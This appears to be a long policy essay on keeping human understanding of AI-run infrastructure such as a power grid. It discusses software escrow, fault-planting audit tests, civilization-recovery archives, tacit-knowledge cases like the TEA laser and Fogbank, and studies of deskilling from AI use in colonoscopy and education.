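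Ordinary escrow costs roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year, according to Virginia's guidance. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists an engineer's analysis at $1,095 per deposit, or $13,140 a year for monthly analysis. A grid AI would cost much more to check, and the staff time spent recording reasons and rewriting procedures would probably cost more than the escrow agent's fees.

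Virginia's model clause makes the supplier pay, though the guidance expects the customer to pay normally. The customer has good reason to, because a bankrupt supplier may stop paying the agent, which VITA's *Source code escrow* notes could delay release just when the customer needs it. ICANN lets the companies that sell domain names use its chosen agent at no additional cost, according to ICANNWiki. An electricity regulator could copy this by paying one agent from a levy on all grid operators. The agent would then answer to the regulator and have less reason to overlook a poor deposit.

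### A test with a planted fault

A successful rebuild shows that the system can run again, but finding out whether people can understand it requires having them try. Codekeeper sells an "Exit Exercise" in which its specialists recover software from the deposit alone, without the vendor or the original developers, and then test the functions that the customer chooses. Zhu and colleagues propose instead testing the team that will take over a system. Before the handover, the team would have to explain the system's scope, apply the relevant knowledge and identify unresolved questions. They caution that delivering documents doesn't show that the team understands the system, and that a good explanation is only partial evidence that it does. They have not tried the procedure on a real team.

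Adding a fault to these two ideas gives a harder test, which the operator could run once a year:

1. The examiner recruits engineers who know power grids but have never worked on this system. They get the deposit, a grid simulator and ordinary engineering tools, and may not contact the supplier or the operator's staff.
2. The examiner plants a fault in the AI and throughout the team's copy of the deposit. Otherwise the team could restore the clean weights and fix the system without understanding it.
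3. The team rebuilds the AI, explains what is wrong, and writes down how the AI will behave in conditions that the examiner chooses.
4. The team corrects the fault. The examiner then runs the corrected AI on cases the team has not seen, to check that the fault has gone and that no new one has appeared.
5. In some rounds the examiner plants nothing, so that a team which always blames the training data will fail.

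The fault should make the AI's answers worse without causing an obvious breakdown. Shelby describes AI systems that keep answering on time and in the right format while their answers steadily worsen. For example, the examiner might lower the recorded demand for cold evenings by 8% in the training data, retrain the AI, and generate new logs in the simulator. The AI would seem normal all summer. The team would have to notice that its forecasts run low only on cold evenings, trace this to the data, predict the shortfall in a hard winter, and retrain the AI on corrected figures.

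The examiner should set the deadline beforehand, based on how long the region could keep using an AI it distrusts. In the earlier example, the operator expected to regain understanding in four months. If a team needed three of those months to find one fault, one month would remain for training dispatchers. Passing once is weak evidence because the team may have been unusually good or the fault unusually easy, so the test should use different faults and engineers each year.

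After a failure, the examiner should let the team question the supplier's staff and should record every question. The next deposit can then include any answers that the supplier can put in writing. Questions that the staff can answer only by demonstrating, or by sitting beside the team while it works, point to tacit knowledge, which the operator can keep only by retaining people who have it.

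## Would archives built to restart civilization help?

Unlike documentation escrow, recovery archives are meant for readers who may not be engineers, and several already exist. If one of them could help people relearn an AI-run system, it would be a cheap addition to a knowledge reserve, since someone else has already paid for it.

### What the archives hold

The best-known archive of this kind is the Arctic Code Vault. On 2 February 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, copied every active public project on the site. Piql, a Norwegian storage company, wrote the 21 terabytes onto 186 reels of film, which went to a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic (GitHub, 2020). The mine houses the Arctic World Archive, where national archives and museums also store records.

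Software Heritage, a non-profit that the French research institute Inria launched with UNESCO, continually collects source code from across the internet. It reports holding 28 billion files (Software Heritage, 2026).

Other projects preserve books. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, began a library in San Francisco in 2014. According to the foundation's *Manual for Civilization Begins*, the library will hold the roughly 3,500 books most essential to sustaining or rebuilding civilization. The foundation asked members and invited guests for suggestions. Memory of Mankind, which Martin Kunze started in Austria in 2012, burns text onto ceramic and stores it in the Hallstatt salt mine. According to Mauthausen Memorial's *Memory of Mankind*, the project is choosing the 1,000 most important books of our time. Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014), a single book sold in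 ordinary shops, is about how survivors could restart farming, chemistry, medicine and power generation.

| Archive | Medium | Expected life | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Code Vault | Film, mostly machine-readable codes | 1,000 years by GitHub's claim | In practice, a computer |
| Software Heritage | Servers | As long as staff maintain it | A computer and a connection |
| Manual for Civilization | Printed books | That of ordinary paper | Literacy in the books' languages |
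| Memory of Mankind | Ceramic | Over 1,000,000 years by the project's claim | Literacy and a magnifying lens |
| *The Knowledge* | Printed book, many copies | That of ordinary paper | Literacy in English or a translation |

The film is officially rated for 500 years, according to Hackaday's *Why Did GitHub Ship All Our Software Off to the Arctic* (2020), so the thousand-year figure is partly a hope.

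Reading the film may be harder than preserving it. Most frames hold compressed data as QR codes. Every reel opens with a plain-text guide in five languages, in which GitHub concedes that decoding the data without computers "would be very tedious and difficult", as PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* reports. Each of a reel's 65,000 frames holds about 1.7 million bytes. Someone who copied one bit a second, day and night, would need more than five months to copy a single frame, and would then have to decompress the data by hand.

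GitHub added the Tech Tree in 2022 for readers without computers. It contains mostly human-readable works on software, computers and the technologies beneath them, along with the text of Wikipedia. Jon Evans, the archive program's founding director, calls it "not so much a guide as a collection of resources" in Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*. Nearly all the works already existed, and their authors were not writing for readers in the distant future.

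Film is cheap to keep in a frozen mine. The Arctic World Archive's founders say in Antena3.ro's *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica* (2026) that permanent storage starts at a single payment of €139 and that they hold more than 130 deposits from 35 countries. The archive became an independent foundation in 2025, partly to raise the capital that permanent storage requires.

The low price does not cover updates. GitHub wrote in its *FAQ* that it planned to review the program every five years and then decide whether to take another snapshot. Its page *Preserving open source software for future generations* still mentions only the 2020 snapshot, so the vault's code is more than six years old. Software Heritage stays current, but this takes a team of around 20 people, according to its 2025 report.

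### Would survivors need one?

The argument for preparing to rebuild starts from uncertainty about recovery. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, argued that the progress of the last few centuries has no historical parallel, and that after a global catastrophe there is some chance, highly uncertain, that civilization would never fully recover. It still considered recovery significantly more likely than not. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is also fairly optimistic about recovery, even after a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. For philosophers who give great weight to future generations, even a small improvement in the odds of recovery could justify the expense of preparing.

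Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, examined this argument for refuges, meaning well-stocked shelters with a permanent staff trained to rebuild. He points out that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover in ways that others could not. Many proposed catastrophes would either kill the people in the refuge too or leave so much intact that nobody would need them. He is doubtful about refuges and suggests that adding to the general stock of skills, capital and food would probably do more good.

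Archives do poorly on the same test, because they would help only if a catastrophe destroyed or scattered ordinary libraries yet left people with the time and education to read. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive a social collapse, which today would mean over 800,000 people. He also expects most buildings, farms and mines to remain. Presumably many libraries would remain too, and survivors would live much closer to them than to an archive in Svalbard.

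The case for archives is stronger if recovery takes several generations. Paper rots in a building with no roof, hard drives fail within decades, and much software exists only on such drives. By then, a durable copy could be the only one left.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, doubts that books would help even then. He imagines about a hundred survivors, too few to support industry or perhaps even farming, who would have to start again with hunting and gathering. Most of what the books taught would be of little practical use to them, so he would populate a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Beckstead thinks such a small group of survivors is unrealistic. If hundreds of thousands survived, practical books like Dartnell's could be useful early on, but a vault of software could help only much later.

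Survivors would also have to know that the archive exists. In *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed*, GitHub worries less about whether the film will survive than about whether anyone will "know or care enough to keep and refer to" the reels. It has put them in a 1,400-kilogram steel vault etched with artwork, so that whoever finds them will see that they mattered. It also arranged for libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and California to keep copies of 17,000 popular projects. The library copies seem the better precaution, because people already go to libraries to look for information.

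### Records for buried nuclear waste

The most careful work on passing knowledge down over centuries concerns radioactive waste. The waste stays dangerous for longer than any state has lasted, and people who no longer know about a repository might drill into it. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran an international project on the problem and published its final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations*, in 2019.

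The project produced a toolbox of 35 mechanisms rather than looking for one ideal archive, and gave guidance on combining them into a single strategy, according to the NEA's summary. The mechanisms include archives, markers at the site, time capsules, regulation, education and art. Some depend on an unbroken chain of people, such as an agency that keeps inspecting the site or teachers who tell each generation about it. Others, such as an inscribed stone, have to make sense to a stranger who arrives after the chain has broken.

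Combining archives, stone markers and local memory makes sense because they fail for different reasons. An archive can burn, or it can survive in an institution whose staff no longer know what the files are for. A stone can outlast the language on it. Local memory ends if the residents move away. As an invented example, suppose each of the three has a 60% chance of failing within 300 years. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is $0.6^3$, or about 22%. If one war would destroy all three, that chance stays near 60%. A second archive in the same capital city therefore adds much less protection than a stone at the site.

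The NEA also worked on what to preserve, since a stranger could not read all the paperwork a repository generates. It proposed a short summary for general readers, called the Key Information File, and a larger Set of Essential Records. The NEA's guide to compiling this set describes a selection of original records that future generations would need to understand the repository and its performance, and to make informed decisions. The set's purpose is much closer to comprehension than that of a list of books for rebuilding civilization.

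The electricity operator from the earlier sections could borrow both documents. A newcomer could not read a whole escrow deposit, and would do better to start with a 30-page summary of how the grid works, when the AI took over and where the other records are. The regulator, a university and the national library could keep copies, so that the summary did not depend on the escrow agent.

The NEA intends people to go on overseeing repositories so that society doesn't forget them, and the records are partly a safeguard in case that oversight lapses. Nuclear waste is also an easier case than a grid in one respect, because a sealed repository changes very slowly and is designed to stay safe unattended. A description of it could still be accurate in 300 years, whereas a description of the operator's AI could be out of date after the next retraining. A region also needs its grid all the time, while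 forgetting a repository does no harm until somebody digs into it.

### Why a collapse is the wrong model

The builders of recovery archives assume that complex technology has stopped working and that people must rebuild from simpler tools. In irreversible incomprehension, by contrast, the AI keeps the power on and the universities are open. People can look up how a transformer works in seconds, but they cannot find out why a particular AI-run grid behaves as it does. A gradual loss of understanding belongs with the slow, harmful cultural changes that Beckstead left out of his analysis because they are not naturally described as catastrophes and refuges would do little about them.

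Suppose the operator's staff stopped trusting the AI and had the entire Arctic Code Vault, already decoded. It might well contain open-source programs for simulating power grids, but they could have downloaded those anyway. It would not contain a model of their own network, because GitHub copied only public projects, or anything about an AI that the supplier built after the copy was made. The Tech Tree would explain basic electronics, which staff with engineering degrees would already know. In Park and colleagues' equations, an archive could greatly raise $\varepsilon$, the capacity to start from nothing, after a collapse, but it would hardly change $\varepsilon$ while ordinary libraries and universities still work.

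Internet Archive Switzerland, a new foundation, is working with the University of St. Gallen to preserve today's AI models for future generations, according to daily.dev's *Internet Archive Switzerland*. These models are closer to what the operator needs, but like deposited weights, they let people run the AI without understanding it. A general collection is also unlikely to include one supplier's dispatch software.

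Recovery archives do give people who have lost understanding a useful record of how others worked before AI. GitHub's Arctic snapshot dates from before AI coding assistants were in wide use, so people wrote nearly all of it. No one could be sure of that for a collection made today. Software Heritage may be more useful for this purpose because it keeps each project's full development history, including the notes in which programmers described each change. The Arctic snapshot has only the latest version of each project, without those notes. With the full history, a future engineer could see what people built and often why they changed it.

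Grid operators and tax offices have no equivalent, because most of their manuals, shift logs and training exercises are private. An archive of how they worked before AI would have to be made on purpose, sector by sector.

Such a record would help most if people could return the system to a state that the old methods covered. The operator could restore the old safety margins on its lines, switch off equipment that no human dispatcher ever used, and accept higher costs. Whether this would be enough depends on how much the region relies on the AI's skill. Suppose the old methods could safely deliver 8,000 megawatts, and the AI has since allowed peak demand to grow to 9,200. On a mild day, when demand is 7,000, dispatchers with the old manual could manage. On the coldest evening they would be 1,200 megawatts short and have to cut off about 13% of demand. Recruits could also learn from the record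 how dispatchers used to reason, but not how the AI reasons now.

A collapse could also happen because people no longer understand the systems they rely on. If AI-run power, water and payments all failed together and nobody could run them by hand, survivors might eventually need the kind of archive that Dartnell and GitHub had in mind. Such archives therefore become somewhat more valuable as dependence on AI grows, but people would turn to them only after the reserves in each sector had failed.

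The operator's record of its old methods doesn't need to be stored on ceramic or in permafrost, because its readers would probably live only a few decades from now, in a country that still had electricity. The former dispatchers could write most of the record in the first years after automation, but the operator would have to pay them to do so before they became hard to find.

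## What cannot be kept in documents?

The former dispatchers could write down much of what they know about running the grid by hand, but probably not all of it. One of them might start a gas plant a little early on certain winter evenings and be unable to say how she picks the evenings. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot write down.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s, and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to the right steers to the right, which pushes her back upright. For a given tilt, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at half the speed she must turn four times as sharply. Almost no cyclist knows this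 rule, and learning it would not help a beginner stay on.

For a knowledge reserve, it matters a lot whether people cannot write something down or just haven't. If they just haven't, the gap is easy to fix while the experts are still around.

### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got above about half that pressure, because at higher pressures the electric discharge that powers the laser tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. The TEA laser, as it became known, was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could build the basic version in a few days.

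For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve such links Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a fellowship or student placement.

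The documents did not convey how roughly the laser electrodes could be made. One source laboratory described their shape in a set of equations and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a second laboratory found impossible. Another British group shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

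Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder working only from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be so long that its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up near the electrode in a metal frame.

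Scientists told Collins about two attempts to learn to build the laser from somebody who had all the details but had never built it, and both failed. A recruit at the electricity operator would probably fail too if their only teachers had approved the AI's plans without ever writing one.

Collins's evidence has limits. He chose a new technique that its inventors did not understand (one of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked), and he says it was unusually well suited to his argument. The early articles were written mainly to claim the invention, and rival laboratories often answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything more. So part of the gap came from secrecy, and better documents could have closed that part. A later article did include scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began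 by telephoning the authors, and changed the electrode material as a result.

### Fogbank

The US Navy's W76 nuclear warhead contains a secret material known as Fogbank. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, planned to make more of it for a refurbishment. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, NNSA had kept few records of the process it used in the 1980s, almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the plant except for a small pilot facility.

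NNSA knew that making Fogbank again was one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot facility meanwhile, and consider a substitute material. The new plant started about a year late. NNSA moved money away from the pilot facility after 2003. Later work there showed that certain techniques strongly affected quality. NNSA also dropped the substitute at first, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

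In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready during the wait.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, reported in its weapons journal article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) that the original material had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and that modern purification removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s did not know the impurity mattered, so even their complete notes might have left it out, and interviewing them before they retired might not have helped either. A plant that had never stopped would probably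 have gone on making good Fogbank without anyone knowing why. If a new purification step had spoiled a batch, the staff would at least have known what had just changed.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that favours arms reduction, reads GAO's findings as evidence of terrible mismanagement, not lost expertise. GAO supports much of this. It found that the new plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly, and it blames an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also takes the Los Alamos article to show that restoring production only needed some emphasis. But in answers on the Center's website, NNSA agreed that retirements had made the task harder, though it insisted that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

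Both explanations can be true. NNSA had to spend time relearning the missing knowledge, and poor management used up the time it had set aside. NNSA had thought two years of practice would be enough. The plant started in about March 2006, and the first finished warhead came roughly two and a half years later, even with national laboratories, a large budget and surviving warheads to help. An electricity operator is unlikely to have all of these.

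### A proof that few people understand

Mathematics ought to be the field where documents are enough, since a proof is itself a document. The classification of finite simple groups is a hard test of this. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Simple groups are those that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, much as prime numbers cannot be factored. The theorem shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in hundreds of articles totalling more than 10,000 pages.

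Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. One part still depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. A few specialists came to recognise the gap, but an outsider could hardly have found it by reading the journals. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

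Almost everything was on paper, but outsiders had no guide to which results were sound, how they fitted together or why the authors had chosen that route. In the 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof to put the argument into one series of books with its starting assumptions stated. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. The tenth of about a dozen planned volumes appeared in 2023, with a younger mathematician, Inna Capdeboscq, as co-author. The experts have spent more than three decades turning a proof that was already in print into one that others can study, and they could do it only because some of them lived long enough.

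Computers offer another way to preserve a proof. In 2012, after six years of work, Georges Gonthier's team finished a machine-checked version of the roughly 250-page proof of the odd order theorem, an early step in the classification. A machine-checked proof leaves out no logical step, and AI could make such work much faster. Zhu and colleagues mention that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. If an AI checked the whole classification, nobody would need ageing specialists to vouch for it. But someone who wanted to understand it would still face thousands of pages without knowing why mathematicians approached the problem that way. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that successful verification does not establish human understanding.

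### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons could in a limited sense be uninvented, contrary to the common view. They draw on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections to show that design depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that knowledge would die with them, and a later programme would have to reinvent the bomb to some degree instead of copying it.

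In The Independent, the same two researchers wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

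Later bomb programmes seem to support the argument. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949 and Britain not until 1952, while Los Alamos held its first test little more than two years after opening. The comparison is loose, because both countries also had to build reactors and make their own plutonium, which could account for most of the time.

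Uninvention could fail for other reasons. Reinventors would know that a bomb is possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists did not, and they would have far better computers. Some designs need less skill than others, and the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design. Knowledge can also move between countries with the people who hold it, so the skill would have to lapse everywhere at once. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the possibility that states seeking weapons recruited unemployed Soviet designers.

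States can also act to keep such knowledge from being lost. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that archivists at Los Alamos were gathering blueprints, manufacturing records and test data to document how and why the country's bombs were built. Arms control advocates objected that much of this was better forgotten. But people still have to be able to interpret the records. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied weapons laboratories, describes scientists trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration at the time as saying that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding would fit on one bus. The United States has since spent heavily on maintaining such skills without nuclear tests.

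A lapse in practice would plausibly add years to the work of making the bomb again, but the stronger claim that it could become impossible looks wrong. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials and institutions. A delay of several years would help disarmament because other states would have time to respond, but for a region that distrusts the AI running its grid, it would be the harm that the reserve exists to prevent.

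### What better recording can add

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, returned to the subject with a case from physics. Western laboratories failed for years to match Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings after a tap. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, using a technique too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded after the two groups exchanged visits. Collins still thought that a small addition to written reports could help others repeat such results. He divided tacit knowledge into five kinds, and better recording would help much more with some than with others.

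| Kind of tacit knowledge | Example | What could preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert holds it back | Laboratories that answered only what visitors asked | A contract that requires disclosure, then a test |
| Mismatched salience: expert and learner notice different things | Where to put the capacitor | Interviews by a newcomer who is attempting the task |
| Ostensive: easier to show than to describe | How to hang the crystal | Video, or preferably a demonstration |
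| Unrecognised: nobody knows that it matters | The impurity in Fogbank | Samples, sensor data, uninterrupted practice |
| Uncognised: people do it without knowing how | Balancing a bicycle | Practice, usually alongside someone skilled |

Video would have helped the laboratory that could not machine its electrodes, because a few seconds of footage of a rival filing electrodes would have shown that precision hardly mattered. Interviews work best when the interviewer is trying to do the job, since experts rarely think to mention what they find obvious. The operator could have a recruit plan next week's outages in front of a retiring planner and record each time the planner interrupts.

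Unlike documents, simulators let people practise, but they contain only what their builders knew to include. If the builders of a laser simulator had overlooked the capacitor's lead, the simulated laser would have worked every time. A grid simulator could leave out a valve that sticks in hard frost at one old power station, even though every former dispatcher allowed for it.

AI could help identify what experts do without noticing. An AI that compared a dispatcher's decisions over 500 winter evenings might detect that she starts the gas plant early whenever the wind drops after sunset, and ask her why. The best recent evidence for this approach comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI trained partly on the conversations of the most successful agents. Those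 with the AI resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices gained most. When the software went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned some of the skill.

Support agents handle thousands of similar conversations in writing, so the AI had plenty of successful examples to learn from, but a dispatcher may meet a record cold snap only once in a decade. Whether the knowledge passes on to people also depends on how they use the AI. Zhu and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that people did worse unaided after unrestricted AI assistance, and Kestin and colleagues (2025), who found that a structured AI tutor helped people learn. If the operator's AI learned the dispatchers' habits and only applied them, the staff would be no better able to run the grid without it.

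Records also need people to use them. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made most of the plutonium cores in today's US warheads, documented its methods thoroughly from 1952 until it shut down in 1989. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the records then went into boxes in a vault and were nearly forgotten. Los Alamos devoted a 2026 magazine issue to preserving, protecting and sharing its weapons knowledge, covering training as well as archives. The laboratory is reporting on its own programmes, and none of this measures how well a newcomer could do the work from the records alone.

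### How much of a reserve must be people?

These cases suggest that at least one person should still practise each skill the operator would have to recover, though they don't support a fixed percentage. Dispatching and outage planning are different skills, and a dispatcher who had only read the planners' notes would be in the same position as the people who had all the particulars of the laser but had never built one.

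One person per skill is too few, because she could resign or fall ill and because some know-how belongs to a group. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge is located in society and that individuals draw on it. In a control room, this might include knowing that when one station's engineer promises power "soon", he means an hour. Experts can also be overwhelmed by requests for their time. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had stopped the development programme for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

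With two or three experts in each of its two jobs, the operator would keep four to six people, or 10% to 15% of its full crew of 40. That is enough to preserve and teach the skills, but far too few to take over the grid overnight. Their salaries would make up most of the reserve's cost, since even four salaries are many times what an escrow agent charges for an ordinary software deposit. A field that works mostly on paper, such as group theory, could keep a smaller share of its experts, provided that a few people continue to read and teach the material.

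Because the AI-run grid keeps changing, the operator would need to pay these experts to keep learning about it as well as to remember what they already know.

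## How fast do unused skills decay, and how much practice prevents it?

The electricity operator must decide how many hours its remaining experts should spend dispatching without the AI, on the real grid or in a simulator. If they practice too little, they forget, but every extra hour adds to the cost of the reserve. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly grid dispatchers forget, so the operator would have to estimate it from evidence on pilots, doctors and students.

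### What pilots keep and lose

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues on skills that people had learned and then stopped using. People lost cognitive skills, and skills that demand accuracy, faster than physical ones. Dispatching is nearly all cognitive, so dispatchers probably forget at the faster end of the range. But the operator's staff haven't stopped altogether, since they still watch the screens, and the meta-analysis doesn't show how much skill watching preserves.

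Pilots are a closer comparison, because automation does much of their flying while they stay in the cockpit. Casner and colleagues (2014) found in simulators that pilots who relied on automation retained their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed to fly by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school.

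If dispatching is like flying, the operator's former staff are a weaker reserve than their years of service suggest. Someone with twenty years at the desk and no recent practice might do worse than someone with five years who practised last month. But the evidence from the 126 pilots is observational, and better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. Comparing pilots with one another also doesn't show how any one pilot's skills decline month by month, which the operator would need to know to set practice hours.

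### Doctors who worked without their AI

The best-known evidence on how AI use affects skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025; reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a tool. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

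Critics doubt that the AI caused the drop, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists their objections. The patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Two secondary measures, adenomas per colonoscopy and advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly, which according to the paper is hard to reconcile with real skill loss.

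Withdrawal time is a serious omission, because a doctor who hurries finds fewer adenomas. But the later group of patients had proportionally more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is nearly the same proportion as the headline result. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), but it points towards a loss. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so any loss seems to have involved the less dangerous growths.

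These doctors averaged 28 years of experience and were still doing some colonoscopies without AI, yet they apparently lost a fifth of their detection rate within three months. A drop that fast looks more like a change of habit than forgetting. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors redirect their attention when a tool reliably does part of the task. Another letter in the same exchange cites eye-tracking work in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on, as a sign that they wait for its markings instead of searching. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

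One such trial has since found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori (who also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
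|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the trial was small, and the confidence interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A loss nearly as large as the Polish one is therefore still possible. Some inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss.

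Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other patients during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, ordinary work would restore some of the skill that former experts in a reserve seem to have lost. But these doctors had used the AI for months, while the operator's dispatchers have gone ten years without dispatching.

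*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study that followed 53 doctors for three years. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving on colonoscopies done without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The study was not randomised, and three years of experience would improve many doctors anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

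### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The doctors in Poland had already learned their skill. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling, the decline of a skill that someone already has, from upskilling inhibition, in which people never get the chance to develop it. They consider upskilling inhibition a danger especially for trainees. In a standing cadre, the recruits face this danger. The operator can offer a former dispatcher refresher sessions, but a recruit who has only ever approved the AI's plans has no dispatching skill to refresh.

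The evidence on acquiring skills is stronger, because researchers have run randomised experiments. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), who divided nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey into three groups. One group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group with ordinary materials such as textbooks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% below the control group on a later exam without it. It also reports that the hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and left no detectable deficit on the exam.

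Adults show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI did not finish the learning task significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Those who handed the work to the AI scored lowest, but the developers chose how to use it, so weaker learners may have delegated more. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) reports trials with 1,222 people who did better with AI but then did worse, and gave up sooner, without it.

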